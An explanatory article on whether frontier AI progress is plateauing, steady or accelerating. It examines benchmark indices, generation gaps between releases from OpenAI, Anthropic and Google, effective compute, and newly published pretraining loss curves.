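# Are AI capabilities levelling off or still climbing? What each new model generation shows about takeoff

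## What plateau, steady progress and takeoff mean

Large language models are AI programs that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and release new ones every few months. With each release, people argue again about how fast AI is improving. Some think improvement is levelling off into a plateau. Others think it is continuing at much the same pace, or that a takeoff is near, meaning a period in which AI contributes so much to AI research that progress keeps accelerating. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd wrote that most people were arguing about a plateau, while people in Silicon Valley were arguing about whether growth was exponential or faster than exponential.

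The two camps often look at the same charts but disagree about what a chart measures, how its axis is scaled, and which explanation a new data point supports.

### How developers make a leading model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect and filter data, then begin pretraining. The model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make the right answer more probable next time. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but is not yet much of an assistant.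 The results of pretraining improve fairly regularly as developers add parameters, data and computing power ("compute"), and researchers call these regularities scaling laws.

Post-training comes next, and its most important part is now reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces whole answers or attempts whole tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program runs. RL with automatic checks produced the "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models use more compute per question, so a developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer.

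Developers then give the model web access, memory, a way to run code, and software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Engineers call this surrounding software scaffolding. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system built on it. Better scaffolding can raise a test score even when the model's weights don't change.

### What counts as a new generation

For some years the meaning of "generation" was clear, because a model with a higher number came out later, had a much larger training run and was more capable. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), cites OpenAI staff for the rule of thumb that each numbered GPT model used about a hundred times the compute of the one before.

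A new model generation no longer always involves new pretraining or more training compute, and a later release is not always more capable. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a study by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 probably also took less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it beats GPT-4.5 on a range of tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 after the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

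Drawing a trend line requires choosing which releases to include. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, tries four methods. One includes only models that beat every earlier model when they were released. Another includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turn the record scores into a daily series, either by carrying the best score forward until a model beats it or by drawing a sloping line from each record to the next.

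Drawing flat lines between releases can make progress seem to speed up when a laboratory is only releasing models more often. If ability inside the laboratory rises by one point a month, a flat line lags behind it by six points on average with one release a year, but by only one point with a release every two months. A laboratory that switches from yearly releases to one every two months will therefore appear to gain five extra points, though its research has not sped up. Sloping lines avoid most of this distortion.

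The most workable way to define a new generation is by performance, as a release from a leading laboratory that is measurably more capable than that laboratory's previous best, whatever its version number or size. The generation gap is the measured difference in capability between the two. The rate of progress also depends on the time between releases, since the same gap means much faster progress after four months than after fourteen.

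### Linear and logarithmic axes

Equal distances on a linear axis represent equal differences (one hour, two hours, three hours), while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal ratios (one hour, ten hours, a hundred hours). A quantity that doubles at regular intervals makes an ever steeper curve on a linear axis and a straight line on a logarithmic one. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* lets readers switch between equivalent ways of stating that line's slope. For example, fivefold growth a year is the same as a doubling every 5.2 months or an increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

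"Twice as fast" usually refers to this slope. If a doubling time falls from seven months to three and a half, the line on the logarithmic chart becomes exactly twice as steep, although the yearly growth factor more than triples, from about 3.3 to about 10.8. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls a change of this kind "twice as fast in log space".

Linear and logarithmic axes can each mislead. On a linear axis, exponential growth always looks as if it took off recently, wherever the chart ends, because the latest doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. A logarithmic axis shows changes in the growth rate clearly, but it makes it easy to miss how large the latest gains are.

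### Four hypotheses

We can measure a model's capability by the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose that length is now one hour and has been doubling every seven months.

A **plateau** is a lasting fall in the rate of improvement towards zero. One disappointing release doesn't count, nor does a slowdown that leaves substantial growth. Hobbs and colleagues compare it to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. A plateau in AI could happen because training methods stop producing gains, investors withdraw or governments intervene. People could still find new uses for existing models.

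Under **steady progress**, the doubling time stays constant, so the logarithm of task length (*y*) rises linearly with time (*t*): *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *b* is the slope. Moore's law is a familiar example, with chip power doubling about every two years over five decades.

The third hypothesis is a **one-off change**, which has two forms. A jump adds a fixed amount to *y* at one date and leaves the slope *b* unchanged. A single change of slope replaces *b* with a higher or lower constant. Either can follow from a discovery or an unusually large purchase of compute, and progress is steady again afterwards.

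**Self-reinforcing acceleration** means that the rate of progress depends on how capable models already are. Better models speed up the research that produces the next models, so each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Whether this loop continues or dies out depends on how much progress each addition of research effort produces.

The table shows the result of each rule over five years. The rules for the plateau, steady progress and acceleration come from Hobbs and colleagues. The jump and the change of slope use invented figures.

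| Hypothesis | Rule | Logarithmic axis | Linear axis | Task length after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | One more doubling, then nothing | Flattens out | Flattens out | 2 hours |
| Steady progress | A doubling every 7 months | Straight line | Ever steeper curve | About 380 hours |
| One-off jump | As above, plus one threefold jump | Two parallel lines with a step between | A step, then the same curve at three times the height | About 1,140 hours |
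| Single change of slope | Doubling time halves after 2.5 years | Straight line with one kink | A steep curve that turns steeper | About 7,400 hours |
| Self-reinforcing acceleration | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Bends upwards throughout | Steeper than any exponential | About 360,000 hours |

The last row should not be read as a forecast. Doubling times that start at 7 months and shrink by 10% each time never add up to more than 70 months, so the rule implies infinite task length before the end of the sixth year and must fail before then. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary", and they stop all their curves at tasks of one month because they doubt that task length is a useful measure beyond that.

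Another curve shows a slowdown, in which each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. It reaches about 29 hours after five years. On a logarithmic axis it gets flatter from the start, but on a linear axis it is still getting steeper at the end, so one person can see a slowdown where another sees runaway growth.

An upward bend is not enough to establish a takeoff, since the definition includes a cause. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020, and Hobbs and colleagues use it as their analogue for accelerating AI, but the reason was a run of new sequencing methods. Sequencers did not design their successors. Todd faces the same difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to stand above the previous trend on some measures, and he offers four explanations:

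- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with competitors. Later models should then fall back to the industry's old line.
- Anthropic made an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute. That brings future gains forward, so the next few releases may look weak, and a hasty observer could take the pause for a plateau.
- Models are learning general skills of planning and correcting their own errors, which carry over from tasks of weeks to tasks of months. Task length would then accelerate even if AI did nothing to speed up research.
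- AI has made Anthropic's researchers so much more productive that the feedback loop has begun.

Only the last of these is a takeoff. Distinguishing it from general skills requires a longer series of scores and evidence from inside the laboratories about how fast research is going and why.

The choice of candidate curves also limits what a test can show. Epoch AI fits eight curves to its data, and the one with the slowest implied growth is a straight line. This comparison can distinguish steady progress from acceleration, but it isn't designed to detect a plateau.

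### Effective compute

Models improve because developers use more compute and use it more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two in a single number. Suppose a lab trains a new model with twice the compute of the old one, and its new methods need half as much compute to reach any given level of performance. The old methods would have needed four times (2 × 2) the old model's compute to get the same result, so effective compute has grown fourfold.

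The example comes from *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey of forecasters by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's full definition is how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the algorithms of the earlier model's day, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses the same idea as the gain in efficiency multiplied by the training compute.

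Multiplying compute by an efficiency factor is simple only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Some methods save more on large training runs than on small ones, so the factor depends on the size of the run used to measure it. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's output, raises a different problem because researchers usually count only the small model's compute. This makes the method look extremely efficient, but it does not let a laboratory build a better model than the large one for the same money.

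Earlier studies defined "the same performance" as equal accuracy at predicting text. METR judged that this misses the gains from reasoning and other post-training, so it asked its forecasters to imagine a panel of experts comparing the models' economic value.

Acceleration can be measured in effective compute. METR defined a threefold speed-up as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This definition concerns only speed, so either a one-time increase in the growth rate or a feedback loop could meet it.

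### Steady and explosive at once

Many arguments about the pace of AI progress concern an index, a single score that summarises many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose an index rises by ten points every year, and each ten-point rise corresponds to tasks ten times as long. Plotted on a linear axis, the index is a straight line, and its growth can fairly be called "steady". But over three years, task length grows from one hour to a thousand hours, which can fairly be called "explosive". The index in this example behaves like a logarithm, so when it rises in a straight line, the thing people care about, task length, grows exponentially.

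Scores can rise by the same amount each year while each gain takes far more compute than the last. If every ten more points require five times the compute, for example, a sceptic can reasonably speak of diminishing returns.

A straight line on an index is evidence of steady progress only on that index. Whether progress in the world is also steady depends on how index points translate into work done. A percentage score on one test is a worse guide because it cannot pass 100%, so it flattens near the top even if the models keep improving. Going from 98% to 99%, for example, halves the errors but raises the score by only one point.

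### Why the difference matters for safety planning

Safeguards, laws and tests for dangerous abilities all take time to prepare, and how much time there is depends on how fast AI capabilities improve. Under steady progress, planners can extend the trend to estimate when a worrying ability will arrive. That estimate will be too late if progress accelerates and reinforces itself, and the error grows the further ahead they look. METR notes that AI developers have said they should monitor the automation of AI research, because it could compress years of progress into months.

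The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work or do harm, while governments that wait may leave people exposed. The curves in the table show how late the evidence can come. After one year, steady doubling gives tasks of about 3.3 hours and the accelerating rule gives about 3.4, a difference too small for any existing test to detect. After two years the figures are 11 and 16 hours, and by the fifth year they differ almost a thousandfold.

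Governments have responded by planning for several trajectories at once. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, describes five futures in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. It gives no probabilities because officials are meant to test a policy against all five. In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, systems that do not act as their makers intended pose severe risks, and competitors racing each other give safety a lower priority. GO-Science expects that AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of scientific knowledge could do serious harm even on the slow trajectory, without dramatic improvements in capability.

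## The record of past generations and past claims of a plateau

People have announced a slowdown at least three times since GPT-4 came out in March 2023: in late 2024, after GPT-5 in August 2025 and, for about a week, after GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview prompted the opposite claim, that progress had suddenly become several times faster. Later releases make it possible to check most of these claims.

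### Generation gaps since GPT-4

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. When the scale launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results come in, so a model can gain or lose a few points after its release.

Most figures in the table come from scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, and the more recent ones come from its later posts. The yearly rates use exact release dates.

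| Earlier model | Later model | Months between releases | Gap in ECI points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-5 | 28.8 | 23.8 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | 12.9 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 14.0 | 2.6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | o1 | 7.2 | 13.9 | 23 |
| o1 | o3 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 13 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0 | 11.1 | 12 |
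| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 1.8 | 4 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.5 | 7.2 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon | 7.8 | 11 | 18 |

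The gaps that end at Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon compare scores from different recalculations, so they may be off by two or three points. GPT-6 Astra's score has also changed. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) first reported it as 166, and by October *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed it as 169. Using the first score, OpenAI would have gained 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6, or 15 a year. With either score, OpenAI gained points faster over that period than between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

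The yearly rates in the last column range from 2 to 27 points, but the industry's best score rose fairly steadily, at 14 points a year, from September 2024 to June 2026. Much of the variation in the rates is measurement error. A recent model's score typically has a 90% interval three to six points wide, as large as many of the gaps between scores.

### GPT-4's year at the top

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford recalls GPT-3 as the first useful model in the series and GPT-4 as the one that aced a bar exam and could help programmers. Epoch's data has no score for GPT-3. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later and better model than GPT-3, scored 113 and GPT-4 scored 126, so the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was probably well over 13 points. People judged later releases by that jump.

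Then no model beat GPT-4 for about a year. Epoch AI found that no model since has led the ECI for as long; o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead in February 2024 by scoring 0.3 points more, a difference far too small to tell the two apart. A chart of record scores would have looked flat at that point. Ten months later, o1 had raised the record by 16 points.

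The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus and that the median model has held it for about seven weeks. Leads can be this short even when progress is slow, because three laboratories of similar strength that each release a model every couple of months will keep overtaking one another.

### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The same month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. There was evidence for these reports, since GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May, scored only 2.6 points higher than GPT-4, released 14 months earlier.

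OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored almost nine points above GPT-4o and two points above Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning, so more pretraining was still helping. But that line rises by only six points a year, and GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had put on sale ten weeks earlier.

The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had come out in September 2024, two months before the reports of a wall. In December OpenAI released the full o1 and demonstrated o3, whose benchmark results Wildeford describes as far beyond what people anticipated. Between November 2024 and November 2025 the best ECI score rose from 137 (o1-mini) to 153 (Gemini 3 Pro), more than twice the gain that the older trend line would have given.

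Epoch AI later estimated that the index's growth sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, well before the reports of a wall. The 8-point figure is unreliable because scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The reports were largely right that pretraining was giving weaker returns, but wrong if read as a forecast for AI as a whole, because developers had already found another way to use compute to make models more capable.

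### GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress. He considered it plausible that by August a model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. GPT-5 came out that month and fell well short. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged that progress had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but with no very large jump, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs far bigger than GPT-4's.

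Greenblatt's main evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. He warned that the faster growth could reflect a single jump at o3, with ordinary progress since. He pushed back his dates for the automation of AI research, but he didn't see a plateau. He reasoned that if AI had been near the top of an S-shaped curve soon after GPT-4, progress in 2025 should have been slower. He expected the next two years to feel steady, with the time horizon doubling about every 170 days.

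Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, took GPT-5 as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most intellectual work) was not imminent.

GPT-5 seemed a small step partly because people compared it with o3. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic gains in both on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but o3, which had been available since April, had already gained 21 of those points.

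OpenAI also had a better system than the one it launched. In a notice from before the launch, quoted by Redwood Research, the company announced that an experimental system had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI did not plan to release a model that capable for many months.

The best ECI score rose from 150 at GPT-5's launch to 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in Epoch's data had beaten that by mid-August. That gain of 12.5 points in a year is slightly below the 14-point trend but far from a plateau. Time horizons grew faster than Greenblatt forecast. He expected models to reach two-week tasks around the start of 2028. If two weeks is 80 working hours and time horizons double every 170 days, models should have reached 12-hour tasks in about September 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached them in February.

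### Claude Mythos Preview

Talk of an acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and February 2026, although neither had the top score on the ECI. Opus 4.5 scored three points below Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, and Opus 4.6 scored just below two OpenAI models. But Todd found that Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, was clearly better at real agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools.

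On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Epoch AI had no official score for it, so the debate relied on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. The AECI includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview 161. On the old trend, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months, but Anthropic made it in two.

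The "over eight months" figure comes from a different calculation. Anthropic had fitted lines to its scores before and after a possible trend break. With the break at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.28 times, so two months at the new rate equal about 8.6 months at the old one. With the break one release earlier, at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8, or 1.86 times. Moving the break by one release therefore cuts the speed-up by more than half. The steeper line also implies a gain of about 11 points in two months, rather than 8. The author noticed a mismatch and acknowledged that the reading by eye might be off.

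Todd was more cautious. He wrote that Mythos Preview was one data point, and of his four explanations he favoured a fluke (or catching up) and an unusually large training run. The model's price was about five times higher, which suggested that it was about five times larger. Forecasting AI Futures partly counters this with Greenblatt's guess that training took around 10^27 calculations, roughly what the industry's long-run trend in training compute would predict for a leading model by then. The run could still have been unusually large for Anthropic.

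The distinction between Anthropic and the industry also helps in interpreting the scores. The technologist Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to the public ECI scale and got about 161 for Mythos Preview, close to the industry trend. Todd first presented this as a discrepancy between two indices, but a reader pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic data, which Naam had only rescaled to include OpenAI's and Google's models. Todd had also heard that 161 was slightly too high because Anthropic had calibrated its scale on the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

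Epoch's later trend line supports the catching-up explanation. The line was at 157 on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which scored 155, and at 159.5 in early April. If Naam's conversion is about right, Anthropic moved from two points below the line to one or two above it. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162 just over two weeks later. But the conversion doesn't show how Mythos Preview would have done on Epoch's own mix of tests. Todd's best guess was that the AECI gives more weight to coding and agentic work, the skills AI most needs to speed up AI research.

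Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were commercially sensitive, though it shared more of them with outside reviewers.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, and its score was back on Anthropic's old trend. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Mythos Preview arrived too late to help build Opus 4.7, so that score is little evidence for or against a feedback loop. Claude Fable 5, released in June, is a better test. At 67 points a year, Anthropic's best score would have risen another 11 or 12 points by then. Fable 5 scored 162.5, half a point above the industry line and close to Naam's estimate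 for Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures had called the jump a probable outlier, and the public record up to the summer supports that view.

### GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced "a new generation of intelligence" on 3 September 2026 and reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. But in the first independent results, the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61 points, and five points below Claude Fable 5.1, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. The next day LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that neither Artificial Analysis nor another tester, Vals AI, had seen a major advance.

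Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Astra joint first with Fable 5.1, six points above Sol. Sol now scored 47, so the firm had evidently changed its index. Lee's first ECI scores put Astra four points above Sol, a larger gain than the trend would give in two months. The leader in Lee's scores also varied by subject, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering.

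The test set-up can matter even more than the choice of test. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) compares two results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model must work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. Both results are large gains over the 0.5% that the best model scored when the benchmark launched.

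Google DeepMind gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it publicly on 13 October. With an ECI score of 166, it brought Google closer to the lead than it had been since February. Gemini 4 Neon followed in November. Artificial Analysis called it a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon, and it cost about 17% less per task.

The largest departure from the trend came on 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored a record 174, five points above Astra, but cautioned that this was "just one data point". Epoch's trend line, fitted to models up to June, predicts 168 for that date, with a 90% range that ends almost exactly at 174. If the trend had not changed, a new record would score that high only about one time in twenty. Astra also scored above the line, and two high scores in a row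 are stronger evidence of an acceleration than one, although Astra was less than a point above the line on its first score and almost four points above it on its later one.

Some gains don't show up in a single index. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little sign that models learned from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly. That apparent limit lasted less than five months. After Neon's release in November, Ou found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Neon, Carbon and Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games, the first models to do so. But when Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

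### Names, sizes, delays and rivals

Claude Fable 5 came out 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8 and scored almost five points more. The implied rate of more than 140 points a year is misleading because Fable and Opus are separate product lines, and the time between their releases doesn't show how long the research took. Version numbers are no more reliable as a measure of progress. GPT-5 got a new whole number although it scored 3 points more than o3, while the decimal releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol added 11 points.

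Google's progress appeared to stall over the summer of 2026 because it was mostly releasing smaller models. After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, the company's main releases until September came from Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models, and its best ECI score rose only from about 155 to 157. Gemini 4 Argon then scored nine points more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was about a month old. Between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, both large models, Google gained 11 points in just under eight months, a little faster than the industry trend.

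Release delays change when progress appears to happen. OpenAI demonstrated o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after it released o1, but didn't put o3 on sale until April. Progress looks like a burst at the end of 2024 followed by a slower spring if we date o3 by its demonstration, but like two evenly spaced steps if we date it by its release. The demonstration date is an imperfect substitute for the release date, because the o3 that customers received was, in Wildeford's view, underwhelming compared with what OpenAI had shown in December.

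Tracking the best score across all laboratories avoids mistaking one company's catching up for faster overall progress. However, it leaves out models that companies haven't released, and it can be unclear which public model is best. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 in October. Using a new statistical method, Bogaart and colleagues estimated a 72% probability that Astra was more capable.

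## Training loss published by the laboratories

Benchmark scores measure a finished model, after reinforcement learning and with any software its developer has built around it. During pretraining, laboratories track a simpler number, which is how well the model predicts text it has never seen. They almost never publish this number, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did within two weeks of each other at the end of 2026. OpenAI's series bends much more sharply than the Epoch Capabilities Index ever has.

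### What log-perplexity measures

Training loss has several names, including pretraining loss, cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each actual token, averaged over all tokens in the test text.

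Suppose that at three places in a text, a model gives the correct next token probabilities of 90%, 50% and 5%. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.11, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average, the loss, is 1.26. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of −1.26 converts the loss back into a probability, 28%. This is lower than the ordinary average of the three probabilities, 48%, because the logarithm penalises the 5% prediction heavily. If the model had given the correct token a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite.

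The same conversion applied to OpenAI's figures gives a typical next-token probability of about 37% for GPT-3.5 (a loss of 0.99), 40% for GPT-4 (0.91) and 47% for a 2026 model (0.76). These differences compound with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the correct text more than three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

A model that predicts well can also compress well, because the compressed file needs to record only what the model could not predict. Dividing the loss by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives the number of bits needed per token, which fell from 1.43 for GPT-3.5 to 1.10 for the model with a loss of 0.76.

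Developers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that the model can't have memorised it. The loss depends heavily on which text they choose. Program code is more repetitive than a novel, for example, so the same model will usually have a lower loss on code.

### Why equal steps cost more and more compute

The scaling law that links loss to training compute has this form:

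*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is a floor that no model can get below, because some of the text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer will choose for a variable. *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from training runs of different sizes, and α is usually small. More compute shrinks only the part of the loss above the floor.

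If the floor were 0.5 and α were 0.1, both invented values, cutting a model's loss from 1.0 to 0.9 would take about 9 times as much compute. Each further cut of 0.1 would multiply the compute again, by about 18 to reach 0.8, 58 to reach 0.7 and 1,000 to reach 0.6.

The law also implies that if compute grows by the same factor every year, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly improvements get smaller. This steady growth should therefore produce a gradually flattening loss curve, and flattening alone is not a sign of a plateau. A curve that gets steeper needs another explanation, such as a surge in compute or much better methods and data. Data can matter more than model design. In the small-scale experiments reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) attributed the larger share of efficiency gains between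 2019 and 2025 to data.

### OpenAI's figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's training losses on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good compressor on a very large amount of data. He therefore thinks that progress in compression is central to understanding progress in AI, and he wants laboratories to use this measure in shared safety standards. He acknowledged that competitors would be able to tell from the figures where OpenAI stood.

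The data cover 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain's (2026) analysis for METR, OpenAI tested them all on one fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. The table gives some of the values. Those for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the 2026 model and the expected window come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal's (2026) news report on Anthropic's reply to Pachocki.

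| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical next-token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| A 2026 model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Window where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2's loss is far below GPT-5.2's, and an internal model's is lower still.

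OpenAI's pretraining loss had levelled off by the time reports of a "wall" appeared in late 2024. But OpenAI built o1, o3 and the early GPT-5 models on GPT-4o's base model, and reusing a base model keeps the loss curve flat whether or not a better one is possible. When OpenAI trained a much larger model, GPT-4.5, the loss fell by almost 0.03. Raschka takes the new figures as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and had only become less exciting than reinforcement learning.

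Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 includes the loss at which a typical next token gets even odds. Nothing special has to happen at that point, and the scaling law does not predict which abilities will appear at a particular loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The window is best read as an informed guess from someone who can see OpenAI's unreleased models.

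### How sharp the bend is

Cotra and Denain plotted the losses against each model's release date and fitted two straight lines to them, which meet in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit.

METR's analysis now puts the later slope at roughly four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site. The range is wide partly because the earlier slope is so close to zero. If the later slope stays at 0.156 a year, an earlier slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of four, and one of 0.016 gives ten. The earlier line also depends heavily on GPT-3.5. Most of the fall before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and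 GPT-4, in less than four months, so without GPT-3.5 the earlier line would be flatter and the ratio higher.

The size of the recent fall depends less on these choices. OpenAI would have needed more than six years to get from 0.90 to 0.76 at 0.022 a year, but only about eleven months at 0.156 a year. If the faster rate continued, a laboratory at 0.76 would enter Pachocki's window in less than five months. But that rate is based on only a few models released over about nine months, and each further step should take more resources than the last.

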